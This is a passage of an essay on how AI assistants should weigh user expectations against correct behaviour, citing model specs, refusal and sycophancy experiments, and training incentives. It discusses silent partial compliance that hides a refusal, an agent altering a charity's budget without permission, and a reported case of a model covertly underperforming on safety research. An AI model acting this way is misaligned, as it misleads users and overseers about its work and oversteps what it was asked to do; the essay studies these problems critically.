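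*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem by arguing that developers should align an AI system with norms suited to its social role rather than with a user's preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A good copy-editor mentions a wrong total, so an assistant in that role should too, even if this worker never expected it. No defensible version of a letting agent's role includes sorting applicants by name.

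Role norms don't fully determine how an assistant should behave, though. Some bosses expect a secretary to tell callers the boss is in a meeting when that isn't true, and many people would consider this part of the job. A general-purpose assistant also moves between roles within one conversation, from copy-editor to accountant to confidant, and each role has its own rules about unrequested advice. A developer can use role norms to work out whose agreement to look for, but still has to decide what to do before anyone has agreed.

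### Deciding what is correct first

The third position is that an assistant should not give up accuracy or justified refusals to avoid displeasing the user, but should still use what researchers have learned about tone and giving reasons. In the words of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

OpenAI's rules have a similar structure. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on the revision, each principle in the October 2026 edition has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root principle in conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system principle. Developers can change principles at the next level, and users can set aside user-level principles by saying so. Guidelines, the lowest level, are the only principles that context alone can override. OpenAI wants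 to make as many instructions as it can guidelines, to avoid being overprotective.

An unspoken expectation can therefore change a guideline but nothing above it. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI stated this limit for its own products, where personalisation must never override a principle above guideline level. This commitment falls under its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new edition.

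A user's explicit statements count for much more. 日本時事新聞 describes an example in which a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts placing the order straight away as a violation, because it ignores the earlier request. It also counts a flat refusal as a violation, because it gives that request too much weight. The assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

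The user's earlier request changes which reply is correct, not just how to word it. That seems reasonable when the user is the only person affected. A user can decide how strictly an assistant should discourage them from eating dessert, but they can't make it correct to cheat a funder by saying they expect it.

The new rule on side effects also uses expectations to define correct behaviour. The model needs explicit, specific permission before it imposes a burden on the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. Under this rule, the agent that discovered at night that the charity's budget was over the limit shouldn't cut the travel money and submit, since a request to finish the application hardly implies permission to change the charity's plans. The charity still misses its deadline, which the worker could have avoided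 by saying in the evening what the agent could cut.

Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that several considerations support at once, so they are little help with hard cases. In a harder case, the charity worker has told the assistant never to comment on figures, and the total is now over the limit. The instruction is explicit, and an assistant that ignores it whenever it disagrees is overriding the user. But the worker probably had rounding and formatting in mind, not an error that disqualifies the application. OpenAI's approach to the lava cake suggests asking whether the worker wants an exception when a figure could make them lose the grant. Asking this reveals that something is wrong, so the assistant has a fair reason to ask once and then drop the subject.

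### Whether this is sycophancy by another route

An assistant that adapts to users' expectations could become better at telling them what they want to hear. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's position is that users can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, and the model's style should adapt to their preferences, but it should not infer a preferred viewpoint from what they seem to want to hear.

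An assistant's manner is distinct from its content in principle, but it is less certain that a developer can change one in training without changing the other. Naveed and Fain's gentle "soft-sycophantic" persona ended with fewer correct answers under pressure than the baseline. However, its instruction to look for merit in people's views was partly about content, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Cheng and colleagues' vignettes are more encouraging, because a friendly style removed most of the penalty for disagreeing while leaving people's view of the conflict about the same. A developer would have to measure accuracy again after every change in manner.

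It could do so with pairs of users. One user tells the assistant that they like frank criticism, the other says that they find it upsetting, and both then submit the same budget. The two replies may differ in warmth, length and order, but both should tell the user that the lines add up to $51,550, that the limit is $50,000, and whether the assistant changed anything. If only one user learns this, the assistant has adapted the content as well as the manner.

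### Whether partial compliance is honest

The same test shows the problem with partial compliance, which leaves out the specifics without saying so. Users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated it about as transparent as an explained refusal, but they did so because the refusal was well hidden.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining, although it need not always give its reasons. Anthropic calls it dishonest to deliver a watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise. Under OpenAI's 2025 edition, the assistant should be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, with some exceptions for confidential information, and then follow the remaining instructions. The passage is mainly about inability, but concealing a decision to withhold something would mislead the user at least as much. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section in the August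 2026 edition called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

An incomplete answer is deceptive when the assistant has decided to hold back something the user asked for and the user would naturally take the reply as its best attempt. Ordinary omissions aren't deceptive, since someone who asks how vaccines work doesn't expect a textbook. But if the charity worker asks for a paragraph saying that an accountant has audited the budget, and the assistant instead writes a smooth one about the charity's financial controls, the worker might paste it in without noticing that the audit is missing. A medical student who gets only general information may conclude that nothing more specific is known and never look elsewhere.

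An assistant can say that it is leaving something out without saying what or why, so it may not need to conceal the omission to avoid showing a malicious user where the limits are. It could give general information and add, "I've kept this general and left out some details on purpose." None of the experiments discussed here tested such a reply, but it would be worth testing. Users might find it less satisfying than silent partial compliance but more satisfying than an explained refusal. If it lost most of partial compliance's advantage over explained refusal, that would suggest people had liked partial compliance largely because they hadn't recognised it. If it kept that advantage, developers could have an honest reply that users also find tolerable.

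### Changing the expectation

A developer can also leave the assistant's conduct as it is and make it less surprising by telling users what to expect. This is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to compromise. One sentence at the start, such as "I'll point out figures that don't add up", applies to every later correction and doesn't require a profile of the user. Telling users in advance also treats them as people who can understand a reason.

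Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, make reasons a condition of refusing responsibly. They want a justification, which must show why the alternative was not possible as well as why the machine made its decision. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis, and one on ethical or legal grounds needs both the norm and the reason the norm exists. They would also let people override some refusals:

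| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability for what follows. For ethical and legal refusals, the user must also argue the point with the machine. This gives users a say, but their expectations have no effect until someone states them and takes responsibility for them.

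However, the scheme lets users override some refusals that they shouldn't be able to. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral, and the table would let the user override that refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues don't allow overrides when others are in physical danger, partly because those people can't consent to the risk. The people who would receive the phishing emails can't consent either, and the sender's acceptance of liability won't get their money back. The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. At one point, a blind user can't override a robot guide dog's refusal to cross in front of a car that is running a red light, but elsewhere users may override refusals meant for their own safety.

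Slavkovik and colleagues present no experiment, and other evidence on whether reasons and overrides make refusals more acceptable is mixed. An explanation helped trust recover in the firefighting game, but reasons barely helped when an AI system often admitted ignorance. Nobody has tested advance notice of a correct refusal or correction. A worker who reads a one-sentence notice in March may also have forgotten it when the first faulty total turns up in October.

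Notices can also become a nuisance, and most people will read only a brief explanation. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's new edition tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. When a request conflicts with the user's stated goal of learning a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, then let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together.

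### The argument for inclusion

The case for giving expectations some place in the target rests on four premises:

1. Correct behaviour sometimes surprises users.
2. The surprise sometimes makes them cooperate less.
3. The lost cooperation defeats the purpose of the correct behaviour.
4. The context predicts when this will happen.

The first premise is very likely true, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the experiments on refusals or corrections asked people beforehand what they expected. One indirect reason to believe it is that ordinary assistants, like Naveed and Fain's baseline, agree with their users most of the time, so disagreement should somewhat surprise them.

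The second premise is only partly supported. Correct behaviour can certainly reduce cooperation, as early disclosure did in the sales calls, but it is much harder to show that surprise was the cause. People in the one-round games exploited AI partners that behaved just as expected, and people kept working with assistants that disagreed with them, at least when researchers were paying them. If surprise isn't the cause, a target that models expectations addresses the wrong cause. The developer might be tempted to model displeasure instead, which is much closer to sycophancy.

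Whether the third premise holds depends on what the correct behaviour is for.

| Correct behaviour | Purpose | If the user stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the budget total | A valid application | The purpose fails, unless the worker fixes the total anyway |
| Asking for the name on a blurry pill bottle | The user identifies the medicine correctly | The purpose fails if the user guesses |
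| Refusing to write phishing emails | Protecting the people who would receive them | The purpose can still succeed, unless another tool writes them |
| Disclosing that it is a machine | Letting people decide who they deal with | The purpose has succeeded, even if they hang up |

Advice and corrections work only if somebody acts on them, so here a developer has a good reason to care about cooperation. Suppose each document the worker brings contains one error. The worker acts on a correction with probability a, and comes back with another document with probability r. If these probabilities stay the same, the expected number of errors fixed is

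a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r).

If a blunt note gives a = 0.6 and r = 0.8 (invented figures), the worker fixes three errors on average. If advance notice raised these to 0.7 and 0.9, the worker would fix seven. Most of the gain comes from the worker returning, which a rating of a single reply can't measure. Silent polishing scores zero however loyal the worker is, because a is zero. The earlier worked score could favour silent polishing if the developer cared enough about cooperation, but counting errors fixed avoids this.

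It would still be unsafe as the whole target. An assistant could raise *a* by exaggerating, for example by warning that the funder will blacklist the charity. The developer has to exclude false and manipulative replies before counting what people do with the rest.

The third premise mostly fails for disclosure and for refusals that protect other people. A developer may still want the assistant to refuse politely, out of consideration for users or so that they keep using it for other tasks. But the developer has no reason to make the refusal less firm or the disclosure less clear.

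### Prediction and profiling

The fourth premise is the weakest for individual users. In ordinary use, even the best model in *UXBench* would mostly raise false alarms. Better predictions might need more information about each user, such as their mood and their past reactions, including how they last took bad news.

Collecting that information could be more objectionable than the surprises it prevents. An assistant that holds back a correction until an angry user calms down is monitoring the user's mood, which the user may never have agreed to. The assistant may also guess wrong. If it infers from a user's name or language that they prefer indirect criticism, it could hedge a correction so heavily that the user misses it.

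OpenAI's new rules limit how a model may use context. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should remember users' stated preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat them, but keep these separate from its own inferences. It must not make unsupported statements about what it has stored or forgotten. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation, even though it might best explain the change.

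These rules restrict how a model uses and reveals personal information, but they don't show that it needs to gather more to predict what will surprise users. In *UXBench*, asking a model to infer what the user was like made it only slightly more accurate, which is a weak reason to build a profile. A developer can get some of the benefit from the type of request alone. Most people who ask for copy-editing probably don't expect the assistant to check their arithmetic, so it can give its one-sentence notice to all of them. People who want something different can say so, and the assistant can then follow their stated preference.

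Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new edition that further limits how the model may use predictions. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but must not treat its forecast of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Similarly, a prediction that the charity worker will dislike the note may be a reason to word it carefully, but the worker hasn't asked the assistant to withhold it.

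### Training without rewarding concealment

If a developer trains an assistant to make its refusals less unwelcome, the assistant may learn to explain them better, as the developer wants. But it can also avoid being marked down for refusing by complying when it shouldn't, or by appearing to comply while doing less than it could. Concealed underperformance is the hardest of these to detect, because neither the user nor the rater sees a refusal.

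In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction scores on a seven-point scale were about 1.3 points higher for silent partial compliance than for an explained refusal, and about 0.8 points higher for an explained refusal than for a flat one. Training on these scores would therefore give an assistant a stronger incentive to hide a refusal than to explain it.

OpenAI offers an analogy in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI could not fully establish why, and it did not trace the behaviour to users' dislike of refusals.

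According to 日本時事新聞, under OpenAI's October rules a model already must not hide relevant information from its overseers or misrepresent it to them, and should raise disagreements through legitimate channels where these exist. But models will have trouble following a rule against hiding reluctance if they are rewarded for hiding it, especially as OpenAI's models already follow its rules imperfectly.

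The developer can remove much of the incentive by changing which replies raters compare. When the assistant should refuse, raters would see only open refusals and choose the clearest and most considerate one. When it should help with part of a request, they would see only replies in which it says what it left out. Users' reactions would then affect how the assistant refuses, but not whether it refuses or says so. To check the result, a tester could give the trained model requests that it should partly decline and count how often it says what it left out.
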